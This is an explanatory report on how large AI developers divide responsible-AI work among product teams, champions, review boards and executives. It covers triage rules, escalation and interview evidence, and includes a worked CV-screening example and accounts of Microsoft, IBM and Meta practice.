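# Tiered governance of responsible AI inside large AI developers, and whether it takes the decisions out of engineers' hands

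## What it means to leave responsible AI to engineers, and what a tiered structure changes

Responsible AI is the work of finding, reducing and answering for harms that an AI system may cause. A chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, or a scoring tool may turn down people it should have accepted. The work starts with testing for such problems and fixing the ones found. Then somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and later explain that decision to a customer, a regulator or a court. In a start-up, the same few engineers may do all of this. Large AI developers, which build models and put them into many products at once, usually divide the work among product teams, review boards, executives and directors. This division determines whether an engineer who finds a problem can hand it to somebody with the power to act on it.

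### Who controls what

A product team consists of the engineers, designers and managers who build and ship a model, feature or application. CSIRO's *AI System Governance Patterns*, a catalogue from Australia's national science agency, also counts data scientists, testers and operators among the people who develop and deploy AI systems. The team controls the data, the code and the tests, so most of what anyone else in the company learns about the system comes from the team.

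A review board is an internal body that examines projects from outside the product team. Its members may be privacy officers, lawyers, statisticians or doctors, depending on the business. At some companies the board can refuse a release, while at others it can only comment on it.

Executives control budgets, staff and launch dates. They can normally overrule a product team, and often the review board too. The board of directors, which is separate from the review board, is the company's legal governing body and ranks above the executives. The directors appoint the chief executive and oversee management, mostly through committees and periodic reports, and they rarely look at individual features. At Microsoft, one board committee's charter covers responsible AI along with privacy and environmental policy.

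The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility in a similar way for the most advanced models. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the chapter, a committee of directors or another suitable independent body oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products own the risks, and they pass narrower duties down to operational managers. A different executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors that work, and internal auditors report on whether it is adequate. This is the three lines model familiar to risk managers, which divides risk work among those who build, those who oversee risk, and independent auditors. The chapter allows a longer chain of duties in complex companies, but the most junior risk owners it names are managers, not engineers.

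An organisation chart can show all of these bodies without making clear what happens to a particular feature. Four questions clarify this: who spots the risk, who decides what to do about it, who can stop the release, and who is accountable if harm follows.

The answer to each question may be a different person. A product manager may decide to launch while a review board has the power to stop her. The person who does the work may also differ from the person who answers for it. Engel and Duske (2025) build this distinction into a chart of governance tasks in *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*. Drawing on the literature and interviews with nine AI governance leaders at multinationals, they concluded that top executives should be accountable, while people in specialised AI roles further down should have day-to-day responsibility. The interviews can show what practitioners think works,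 but not whether companies organised this way cause less harm.

### Three ways of leaving it to engineers

The simplest way to leave responsible AI to engineers is to assign nobody else to it. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 technical practitioners about how their organisations govern AI. Four of them, one at a technology company, reported no review board, written policy, responsible officer, audit or training. The researchers chose this small sample for variety, so it shows that the arrangement exists but not how common it is in the industry.

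When a company assigns nobody to responsible AI, the work falls to engineers by default, and many of them may not know that it is theirs. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2020) cites a 2011 study in which most of the IT professionals surveyed said that management or clients, not they, were responsible for the legality of the systems they helped to build. That evidence is old and comes from research on privacy, but the problem is general. A risk goes unmanaged when executives and engineers each assume that the other group is dealing with it.

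A company can also appoint other people but give them only an advisory role. Eight of the practitioners Hadley and colleagues interviewed had a review board, and three of those boards had no decision power, including the only one at a technology company. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, found something similar at a multinational with more than 50 business units. (Several of them work at LVMH, the luxury-goods group, so this is a company that uses AI in retail, not a frontier developer.) The group had a charter of principles, but such central guidance tended to be advisory and short on detail. How much it influenced a business unit depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether the unit had a local enthusiast. So advice can work, but the result for an engineer depends on whether their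 manager is sympathetic.

The remaining way of leaving responsible AI to engineers is harder to see, because others formally make the decision but rely wholly on what the engineers report. One health-sector board in the interviews by Hadley and colleagues could approve or reject a tool by unanimous vote, yet it reviewed only documentation. A board that meets once a month could hardly do otherwise. But when the same engineer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the summary, and nobody on the board can check the work behind it, the vote depends on what that engineer thought was worth mentioning.

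### How tiers differ from an ethics office

A single ethics office is a central team that advises on or reviews responsible AI, with no assigned counterparts in product teams and no fixed route to executives. A tiered structure gives defined duties to product teams, a review board and executives, and sets rules for passing cases upward. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes one such structure, with product teams, review bodies and a council of senior executives. A tiered structure differs from a single ethics office in four ways, and a company can have some of these features without the others.

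One change is that product teams include people assigned to work on responsible AI. A champion is a member of a product team or business unit who has a responsible-AI role, usually on top of another job. Champions attend planning meetings, so they hear about a feature while it is still easy to change, whereas an ethics office has to wait for someone to write to it.

Another is written rules for triage, or sorting projects by risk to decide which ones need review outside the product team. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about 48 a week, and more than 450 reviews of what the company calls sensitive uses. Few central teams could study that many closely, so some sorting is unavoidable. Without written rules, engineers do the sorting themselves whenever they decide whether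 to raise a feature with the ethics office.

Decision rights can also sit above the product team. A decision right is the recognised power to approve, change, delay or stop a project, and a body may be senior and well informed without having one. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a launch forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while a council of senior managers and directors on long-term AI questions only makes recommendations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* warns that a central team with unclear decision rights has responsibility without the authority to fulfil it.

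The last difference is that a tiered structure has a fixed route to executives and directors. Escalation means passing a case to a higher tier because of a rule, a disagreement or the size of the risk. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that high-risk projects at the multinational they studied often had no single escalation path. Business units sometimes dealt with incidents after deployment without telling the rest of the organisation, so another unit could repeat the mistake.

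Instead of using tiers, some organisations give the ethics office or one senior officer a veto. Four of the practitioners whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed had a single person with the power to approve algorithms. The arrangement won praise for its speed and clear chain of command, but drew complaints about overwork, conflicts of interest, gaps in one person's knowledge and the disruption when that person left. A veto also covers only the projects its holder hears about, so without champions and triage rules it still depends on engineers coming forward, even if a second or third officer is added.

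### Centralised, decentralised and hub-and-spoke forms

Companies also differ in where they put their responsible-AI staff, which people often confuse with the question of who decides. In a centralised structure, one team sets the rules and reviews projects for the whole company. Every project gets the same treatment, but projects have to queue for review. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership, one of 12 experts whom MIT Sloan Management Review consulted, objected that putting every project through the same process becomes a handicap when a project is complex. In a decentralised structure, each business unit runs its own process. The process fits local conditions, but standards diverge and nobody can add up the risks across the company.

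The hub-and-spoke form combines centralised and decentralised management. A central team, the hub, writes the rules and decides the hard cases, while people inside the product teams, the spokes, apply the rules day to day. Most specialists seem to want something like this. On the panel, 11 of the 12 experts favoured a mixture, although only half of them had agreed with the unqualified statement that management should be centralised.

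A company can adopt a hub-and-spoke structure and still leave the decision with the product team. Microsoft uses the term for its own structure in an undated training course, which describes champions who inform decision-makers instead of policing them, and senior leaders who make the final decision on the most sensitive cases. Since these champions only provide information, someone else in the structure must have the power to say no.

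A tiered structure doesn't necessarily take decisions away from product teams. The framework that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose has three layers: shared minimum standards, a central layer of advice and tools, and local implementation. Business units carry out their own reviews, and the paper recommends "visibility over control". That may suit a group of 50 semi-independent companies. In an AI developer whose product teams are rushing to ship, it could improve the documentation but leave the launch decision where it was before.

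### A CV-screening feature, two weeks from launch

Suppose a product team has built a feature that ranks job applicants' CVs for recruiters. Two weeks before launch, an engineer tests it on old CVs from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The model shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. She suspects that it marks people down for gaps in employment. Retraining and retesting the model would take five weeks.

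Suppose first that the company has an ethics office that can only advise. The engineer writes to it on Monday, and on Friday it replies that the team should postpone the launch. The product manager has promised the feature to a large customer, and her targets include the launch date. She adds a line to the user guide telling recruiters to check the rankings themselves, and keeps the date. She has broken no rule, and the engineer can now drop the matter or fight it alone. If the engineer had never run the comparison, or never heard of the ethics office, the office would not have known that the feature existed.

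In a company with three working tiers, the team's champion would have filled in a triage form for the same feature months earlier. The form asks whether the feature could affect anyone's chance of getting a job. That is a question of fact, and a yes sends the project to the review board whether or not anyone on the team is worried. Microsoft has a comparable trigger for systems with a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities. The bad test result would still arrive only two weeks before launch. But there would be a release gate, a point that a product or model cannot pass without a recorded approval, and the review board would not yet have given one.

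The review board asks for the raw results, and a statistician on the board repeats the comparison. The board then lets the team choose between launching on time with the ranking switched off and waiting five weeks. The head of the division objects because the customer is paying for the ranking. Under the escalation rules, the dispute goes to a named executive, who hears both sides and upholds the review board's decision in writing. If she had overruled the review board, she would have had to sign the decision to accept the risk, and the directors would have read about it in their next report.

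Tiered review can delay a launch. One finance practitioner told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk approvals could be nearly instant but that complex ones took between two weeks and a month. A product that first reaches a review board two weeks before launch may therefore miss its date even if nothing is wrong with it. The tiers also don't guarantee the better outcome, since a different executive might have sided with the customer. But real companies do sometimes turn down business on such grounds. In 2019, a review committee in Google's cloud division decided against a creditworthiness product because it could have disadvantaged people by gender and race.

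A third company has the same three tiers on its organisation chart. The engineer fills in the triage form herself, including whether the project is "high risk", which is a matter of opinion. She ticks "medium" because recruiters will make the final choice. For medium-risk projects, the review board reads a two-page summary, which she also writes. The template requires overall accuracy, so she reports that the model agrees with past recruiters 91% of the time. It does not require a comparison between men and women, which her manager thinks can wait for the next version. The board approves the feature within a day, as it has approved everything else that year. The executive sees a green light on a dashboard, and the directors read that every launch went through review.

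| | Ethics office that only advises | Three working tiers | Three tiers on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spots the risk? | The engineer, if she thinks to look | The triage rule catches the feature; the engineer finds the gap between men and women | The engineer alone |
| Who decides? | The product manager | The review board, or the executive after escalation | Formally the review board; in practice the engineer, through what she writes |
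| Who can stop the release? | Nobody outside the product team | The review board and the executive | The review board, but nothing it reads gives it a reason to |
| Who answers for the result? | Nobody clearly: the office has its memo, the manager has her user guide, and the engineer knew | The executive who settled the dispute, under the directors' oversight | An executive in theory; after a complaint, probably the engineer whose form was wrong |

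The third company may be the worst of the three for the engineer. At the first, the ethics office's memo proves that she raised the alarm. At the third, the form and summary on file have her name on them, and the review board can truthfully say that nobody told it.

The second and third companies look identical from the outside, and their records might distinguish them where a policy document would not. An auditor could count the projects that reached the review board because a rule required it rather than because an engineer volunteered them, or the launches that the board delayed or changed. She could also ask when a board member last opened raw test results. A board that has never changed a launch may have excellent product teams, but it is more likely seeing only what those teams choose to show it.

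### What engineers still have to do

Every tiered structure still needs engineers. In all three companies, an engineer found the gap between men and women, and the statistician in the second could check the result only because the engineer had run the test. *Engineering Privacy by Design* quotes the philosopher Sabine Roeser, who wrote that engineers "can influence the possible risks and benefits more directly than anybody else". A company that moved all testing to a distant review board to spare its engineers the blame would be taking it away from the people best placed to notice that something is wrong.

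So the objection is to making engineers handle responsible AI alone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility among the companies in an AI system's supply chain according to what each one contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The same test works reasonably well inside one company. The engineer contributed the model and knew about the 210 and the 300, so it is fair to hold her responsible for testing it honestly and reporting the results. She did not control the launch date or the contract with the customer. Whether to launch anyway depends on the law, money and how much unfairness to strangers the company will accept, and her expertise in machine learning gives her no special standing to decide that alone.

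## What engineers and ethics staff do when nobody above them decides

In three studies published between 2021 and 2023, researchers interviewed 78 people who built AI systems or tried to make them less harmful. Many worked where no review board or executive was clearly responsible for deciding. Most of the interviews predate the boom in generative AI, so they describe an earlier period, but they show in unusual detail how the work falls to individuals.

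### The people the researchers talked to

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. They included engineers, lawyers, product managers and policy staff, all with some role in responsible AI. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. Most commonly, they were unsure who was supposed to do what. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model already on its way to release. The researchers found their interviewees through contacts and referrals, and spoke only to people who already cared enough to be doing the work. Of the 26, 21 lived in the United States.

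For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 engineers from universities, open-source projects and eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. Most accepted that AI could do harm, but they often thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their agency, capability or responsibility. "I don't have time allocated during my normal week to think about" responsible AI, one said, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. All but one of the interviewees were men. The study also focused mainly on engineers who pass components on to other companies, so its findings may apply less well to a developer that builds both the model and the product.

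*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to a large AI developer. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Most of the ethics staff found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but they lacked the authority to require a change before launch, so they spent much of their time persuading people. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs", meaning people who try to change an organisation through influence because they have no formal power over it. The team contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. It is hard to know which way these refusals skew the results, though the people with the worst experiences may be the ones who couldn't talk about them.

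None of the three teams compared companies with and without tiers, or measured harm to the public. The interviews can show how responsibility falls on individuals, but whether a tiered structure would prevent this is mostly a matter of inference.

### Engineers build parts, but the harm comes from the whole

Programmers divide large systems into modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. This is good engineering. Widder and Nafus argue that it also shapes what engineers feel responsible for.

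One interviewee had built a machine-translation demo from an existing open-source framework. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because he hadn't written it. He also didn't think it was his job to fix biased translations, because the demo was meant to show speed and accuracy. He assumed that the next engineer in the chain would know about bias, and that the final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use. Each step is reasonable enough, but if the next engineer reasons in the same way, nobody checks the translations for bias.

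The same thing can happen inside one company. A user-experience researcher told Widder and Nafus that software engineers usually filled in the ethics assessments because that was not his role, even though he was the one who talked to customers. Another interviewee, who was building a body scanner, was given assessment questions about the wider business that he felt he had no authority to answer.

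A tiered structure can fix much of this. A triage form can send the question about customers to the person who meets them and the question about test results to the person who ran the tests, and a review board can then read the answers together. Widder and Nafus propose three remedies, the most modest of which is similar. Somebody with authority beyond a single module would spell out which duties belong to developers and which to sales, legal or user-experience staff. The other two go further. One is to strengthen the links between companies, for example by having customers question suppliers about their training data. The other, which few large developers are likely to try, is to give up modular development and build each system slowly, alongside the people it will affect.

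Adding tiers can also make the problem worse. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the conditions that prevent accountability for AI, responsibility can become so diluted among roles, teams or hierarchical levels that no single person answers for a bad outcome. A tiered structure has all three. If a champion, a review board and an executive each sign the same form, each can assume that one of the others read it properly. The obvious protection is to name one person as responsible for each decision.

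A company's internal governance structures apply only within that company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that suppliers tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when components from several companies interact. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. Newer work, such as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), also claims that modularity disperses responsibility, but it relies on the interviews by Widder and Nafus, so it isn't new evidence. A developer's review board can refuse to supply a customer or insist on conditions in the contract, but it can't see what the customer does with the model unless the customer allows it.

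### The launch date has an owner

At the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, senior leaders set the launch dates and the main measures of success, such as revenue or monthly users. Product managers controlled the time and money for meeting them. Promotions depended on how much employees contributed to those measures. So a product manager who delayed a launch to retest a model would hurt their own results for the sake of work that the company didn't measure.

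Ethics staff then had to make their case in the company's terms. James (all names are pseudonyms) was an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone produce such evidence while he was there, and without it the feature stayed as it was. When ethics staff showed engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no agreed score and no legal standard to supply one.

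With a release gate, the product team must show that the feature is fit to launch, whereas James had to show that it wasn't. A review board can set a threshold so that engineers don't have to invent one. Executives can change the company's targets. Somebody advised Dave, who worked in trust and safety, to get the chief executive to make fairness one of the company's main metrics, because "that would have just changed everything".

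Moving a decision up to executives doesn't remove the pressure to ship, because they have investors to satisfy and feel that pressure at least as strongly as the engineer does. Rakova and colleagues found that even where organisations had begun to build formal processes, rigid incentives could discourage people from dealing with the problems they identified. Tiers help the engineer by putting the conflict between safety and revenue in front of someone with the power to resolve it, but that person may still choose revenue.

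### Ethics staff hear about the product late

Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained the model and were about to deploy it. By then, changing the dataset meant retraining the model and missing the launch date, so the team could accept only quick changes. The team also came to think that ethics staff cause delays, which gave it little reason to consult them earlier next time. Gabriel, a philosopher by training, thought that most of the anger would go away if the conversation happened at the start. Several interviewees also recalled a case where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all, which is easy to suggest at the first planning meeting but almost useless to suggest in the week before launch.

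Some teams never consulted their company's responsible-AI staff. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that he had not needed to consult its fairness team. He said that a small team could not audit every product and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Yet academics had publicly criticised the algorithms in his part of the business for racial bias several times. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company, so the other five could not have chosen to consult one, though six people are too few to prove much.

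Tiers can probably do more about lateness than about any other problem in these interviews. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that already required an impact assessment at the start of development and sent any "sensitive use" to a committee for approval. They mostly liked this process. The requirement matters, because Siva would not have filled in an optional form. But an early form can only catch problems that people can foresee. Some faults appear only once there is a finished model to test, and others only after the public starts using it.

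### It depends on whom you know

Ethics staff couldn't insist, so they learned to be tactful. Before presenting results, Dave found out who on the product team had influence and made sure those people were in the room. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. These methods worked well with curious teams. Ethics staff sometimes gave up on indifferent or irritated teams and went where they were welcome, so the teams that most needed scrutiny may have received the least.

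Rakova and colleagues heard much the same in 2019. Whether people could resolve an ethical dispute often depended on their network of trusted colleagues, and several had been heard only because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team described trying to carry his or her concerns between that team and management. More senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny. Such networks are also fragile. James had three managers during a three-month internship, and with each change he lost knowledge of what the company had already tried.

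Written triage and escalation rules would help here because they apply to indifferent teams as well as curious ones, but they won't replace goodwill. Champions learn about problems mainly from colleagues, who tend not to confide in someone they see as an inspector. Ali and colleagues note that security and privacy, the two fields their interviewees most often cited as models of formal process, still rely on individual advocates inside software teams.

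### Objecting costs the objector

Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left because he thought that if a serious problem appeared close to launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to tell the team to pull the product. He had no protection if he did. He thought companies put this pressure on people who are often too junior to make such decisions. Sam, who had moved from a large technology company to a non-profit, said that loudly calling for a halt was risky because the process didn't provide for it. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

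Other people object quietly. One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed worked on a team that used computer vision for quality control in factories. A potential client asked the team for a system to track the movements of garment workers instead. She watched the client's footage and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. When they stopped for a rest, the system would record that they were doing nothing. Nobody on her team wanted the job, so they kept putting it at the bottom of the list until the client went away.

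That outcome is hard to regret, but the company learned little from it. No manager had to decide whether to sell surveillance of factory workers, and the next team would have found no warning on file. If the client had been more patient, or the engineer more worried about her next appraisal, the project might well have gone ahead.

An escalation rule makes this kind of objection less personal. If any system for monitoring workers must go to the review board, an engineer who sends one there is following procedure and doesn't have to accuse anyone. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine-learning conference, several of the 13 groups went further and asked for a veto that no other consideration could override. They wanted people at many levels to hold it, from individual employees with whistleblower protection up to investors and board members. This would protect the objector,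 but it would also let one mistaken person permanently end a project, which is perhaps why companies usually prefer an appeal to an executive.

Neither arrangement completely removes the career risk, because the engineer's manager still writes her appraisal and knows who sent the project to the review board.

### What newer studies add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest update, reviewing 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Some findings from the older interviews are out of date. Early studies found lone advocates improvising, but those from 2023 onward more often found dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and oversight committees. Some employers had made good documentation part of people's performance targets. In one of the reviewed studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners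 in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

The shift in power was smaller. More than 120 of the 161 papers, including some from 2024 and 2025, mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. The count covers papers that report the complaint, so it doesn't show how many companies deserve it or, because it pools six years of papers, whether the problem has changed over time. Internal review boards remained rare and often lacked clear authority, a finding that rests partly on the interviews by Hadley and colleagues. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, so they have inside knowledge of the subject but aren't fully independent of it. Most of the studies reviewed concern older, predictive systems. The reviewers say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and they call for research inside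 OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

Smaller studies have found something similar. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, and concluded that companies were not putting ethical guidelines into practice in day-to-day engineering. Only about three of the 51 were AI software engineers by job title, so the study is weak evidence about large developers. The industry interviews in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) are more suggestive. In 2019 individuals were asking whose job this was, but in these interviews some departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance and thought another department should take it. Some organisations had responded by forming steering committees.

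Engineers still disagree about how much responsibility they should take. In the interviews for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), some of which date from 2023, some developers described responsibility as diffuse, while others told their peers to accept it. One argued that developers could not blame the data. Better tools won't settle this disagreement. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's 2025 synthesis of the literature, lists the power to act and modularity among four common barriers, and finds that technical fixes do not reach all the levels at which those barriers operate. For example, an engineer can use a fairness toolkit to find that a model is biased and still have no say over its launch.

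### The case for trusting the engineers

The interviews also support a serious argument against moving decisions upward, because the people closest to a system see risks that reviewers miss. The engineer who watched the garment workers may have been the only person at her company to look at the footage. The client called the project "object tracking", and a review board that read only that description would have had no reason to worry. Another team that Widder and Nafus came across had built tools for detecting whether an image contained a face, and had removed the parts that would have made it easy to identify the person. An outsider might not have known that those parts mattered.

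Knowledge can also get lost when product teams hand ethics work to others. Ali and colleagues found that some teams tried to hand all of it to ethics staff, although only the product team understood the model well. A tiered structure could encourage this, because an engineer who knows there is a review board may feel that looking for problems is the board's job.

Engineers who work closely with the code can still be far removed from the harm it might do. A student building cancer-detection software told Widder and Nafus that he did not know what the X-ray machine looked like or how it gathered its images, so he could not judge the limits of his data. A military AI researcher was concerned about measurable bias in the weapons but less about whom his customers would choose to target. Training is also a weakness. In more than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even people with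 responsible-AI duties often lacked the expertise for them, and data scientists in one study trusted charts they did not fully understand. Reviewers can have the same gaps, which is a reason to have both groups look for problems.

As with the CV-screening feature, this evidence supports listening to engineers more than it supports leaving them to decide. But executives can also decide without listening. Another of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with them and didn't think everybody should have to take part in such decisions, but he wished that taking part had been possible. A review board could offer that chance by inviting whoever found the problem to the meeting and telling them afterwards what it decided and why.

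## Assigning roles in product teams and deciding which projects need outside review

At a large AI developer, whether a project reaches the review board usually depends on the product team's champion and a triage form. If either fails, people higher up may never notice, because the project doesn't appear on their agenda.

### Champions and focal points

Corporate vice presidents from every part of Microsoft's business sit on its Responsible AI Council. Below the council, Microsoft selects division leads to help the vice presidents put policy changes into practice, and champions in the product groups support the engineers day to day.

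Microsoft explains what the champions do in an undated article about its IT division. Each organisation within a division has one or more lead champions, who direct a team of champions. When engineers start designing an AI system, they have to register it in an internal portal, describe it and name the champion who should review it. Certain answers, such as a plan to publish the tool outside the company, trigger further requirements. Before release, the engineers fill in a much longer assessment covering the data, the possible harms and the safeguards. If the system uses generative AI or has a sensitive purpose, specialists in security, privacy and AI policy review it too. The division had more than 80 AI projects under way when the article appeared.

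So champions now review projects as well as give advice. In 2020, *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI*, by O'Brien, Sweetman and two other Microsoft employees, described the original job as mostly advisory. Champions needed commitment more than seniority. They explained the company's principles to colleagues, helped them apply those principles, warned leaders about possible harms and escalated sensitive uses. In a sales team, a champion might look at what a prospective customer was asking for.

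IBM calls its equivalents focal points. They represent the business units and have training in AI ethics, and in 2023 IBM described them as the first people to contact with a concern. They look for problems in each use of AI, reduce the risks they can and escalate others to the company's AI Ethics Board. According to *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021), the board needs them because a central body could not oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries by itself. Focal points hold official roles, but IBM also has a separate "advocacy network" of volunteers who promote AI ethics among their colleagues.

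Neither company publicly describes these jobs in full, and both leave out much of the information needed to judge how much power these people have.

| | Microsoft division leads | Microsoft champions | IBM focal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, though the IT division looked for "early adopters and enthusiasts" | Undisclosed |
| What do they do? | Put policy changes into practice and connect the division to the council | Advise engineers, review impact assessments and escalate sensitive uses | Identify concerns, reduce risks and escalate to the AI Ethics Board |
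| Whom do they report to? | They support a corporate vice president; the formal reporting line is undisclosed | A lead champion directs this part of their work; who appraises them is undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| How much time do they get? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; in 2020 they all had other full-time jobs | Undisclosed |
| Can they stop a release? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Time may be the most important of these gaps. A champion who had half a day a week for eight projects could give each one half an hour, which is enough to read a form but not to repeat a test. The champions and leads Microsoft names in its IT division are also engineers and product managers. If their promotion depends on that other work, they will probably cut the time for reviews first when a deadline approaches.

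How champions are appointed also matters. Enthusiasts are likely to do the job well, but the teams that most need a champion may not have any. A product manager who picks her own champion may pick someone who won't challenge her. A central office could appoint champions in every team, including the indifferent ones, but it might choose people who know less about the product or whom the engineers don't trust.

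It is also unclear what happens when a champion objects to a project. In Microsoft's IT division, a system can go live once it has cleared its requirements and reviews, so a champion could in theory hold up a release by declining to clear it. Microsoft doesn't explain whether anyone can overrule the champion or how often this happens. IBM's focal points can escalate a case, but IBM doesn't say whether the project must wait in the meantime.

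For a company designing the role from scratch, a reasonable compromise is to let champions escalate concerns to the review board without the product manager's permission, and to hold the release until the board replies. Champions then don't need a veto or the expertise to justify one, and they don't have to win an argument with colleagues they must keep working with.

A champion can't replace engineers who can recognise problems themselves. IBM trains all its employees in a method called "ethics by design" and requires every business unit to adopt it. Microsoft ran workshops for more than 3,000 engineers on how attackers might misuse AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. A company learns more by counting the concerns that trained engineers raise with champions than by tracking attendance, which is easy to measure.

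When champions stop working as intended, the signs are usually undramatic. A champion may have escalated nothing for a year, a post may stay empty after its holder changes jobs, or forms may arrive only in the week before launch. A lack of escalations is only a reason to look more closely, because some teams, such as one that builds search tools for internal documents, might have nothing to escalate.

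### Microsoft's triggers and questionnaire

Microsoft uses three triggers to pick out Sensitive Uses, the projects that need closer review. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of the following:

- a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare;
- significant physical or psychological injury, which is a danger with safety-alert systems in industrial workplaces;
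- restrictions on human rights, for example if computer vision in public spaces discourages people from assembling.

Projects that meet one of these triggers go to a central team, which works with the engineers on the risks and safeguards. Because the triggers include misuse, a team cannot escape review by describing only what it hopes customers will do.

Words such as "consequential" and "significant" still call for judgement, and an engineer in a hurry may apply them too leniently. Microsoft has recently changed how it sorts generative AI projects to rely less on judgement. Employees answer a small set of fact-based questions, and software gives them the requirements that match their answers. The company doesn't list the questions in its report, but one of them might be whether a system reads medical records. It is much easier for an auditor to prove that such an answer is false than to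 prove that a "medium risk" rating is wrong.

Automatic routing takes the decision about outside review away from the engineer. She supplies the facts, but whoever wrote the questions and routing rules has already decided which facts call for a review. A company should therefore name a person responsible for the questionnaire, or the engineer who followed a badly written rule will be blamed for it.

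New kinds of product can fall outside the written triggers. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went to Sensitive Uses review because of its agentic capabilities. None of the three triggers mentions autonomy, so somebody either read them broadly or applied another rule. An engineer who read them literally might have decided that the product didn't need review. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's health records, was a more obvious candidate. Since 2025, Microsoft has run an Emerging Technologies programme to advise teams on new capabilities, such as long-term memory, that its formal policies may not cover yet.

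Microsoft reports about 450 Sensitive Uses cases in the year to June 2026 and nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, but doesn't state how far the two counts overlap. Dividing the first by the second gives 18%, but this isn't the share of projects that Microsoft escalates. Copilot Cowork probably belongs in both counts, while a sensitive system built on older, predictive AI would belong only in the Sensitive Uses count. Microsoft also gives no total for its AI projects, so the proportion it reviews can't be worked out from either count.

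The Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019. Almost a quarter of them came in the latest twelve months, which is nearly twice the average rate of the preceding years. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or other forms of autonomy.

Nearly 30% of the cases were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft had given extra support to the responsible-AI staff who work on custom systems and submitted these cases. Custom systems may be riskier than standard products, or the company may have more people looking for risks in them. Any count of escalations is ambiguous in this way, because a division may have few cases either because its projects are safe or because its champion has no time.

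Microsoft has added quality control to check whether release assessments fit the projects. It doesn't publish an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many projects should have gone to the central team but didn't.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has taken automation further. Its reviews cover many kinds of product risk, from privacy to misinformation, and are only partly about AI. For years, human assessors had to approve updates to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before release. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the company intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

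They had obtained internal documents describing the new process. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements. Before launch, the team itself would verify that it had met them. People would still review some projects, such as those involving new risks, but no longer by default. The product team would decide whether to ask for a human review. Meta was considering automation even in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. For users in the European Union, decisions would stay with the company's Irish headquarters.

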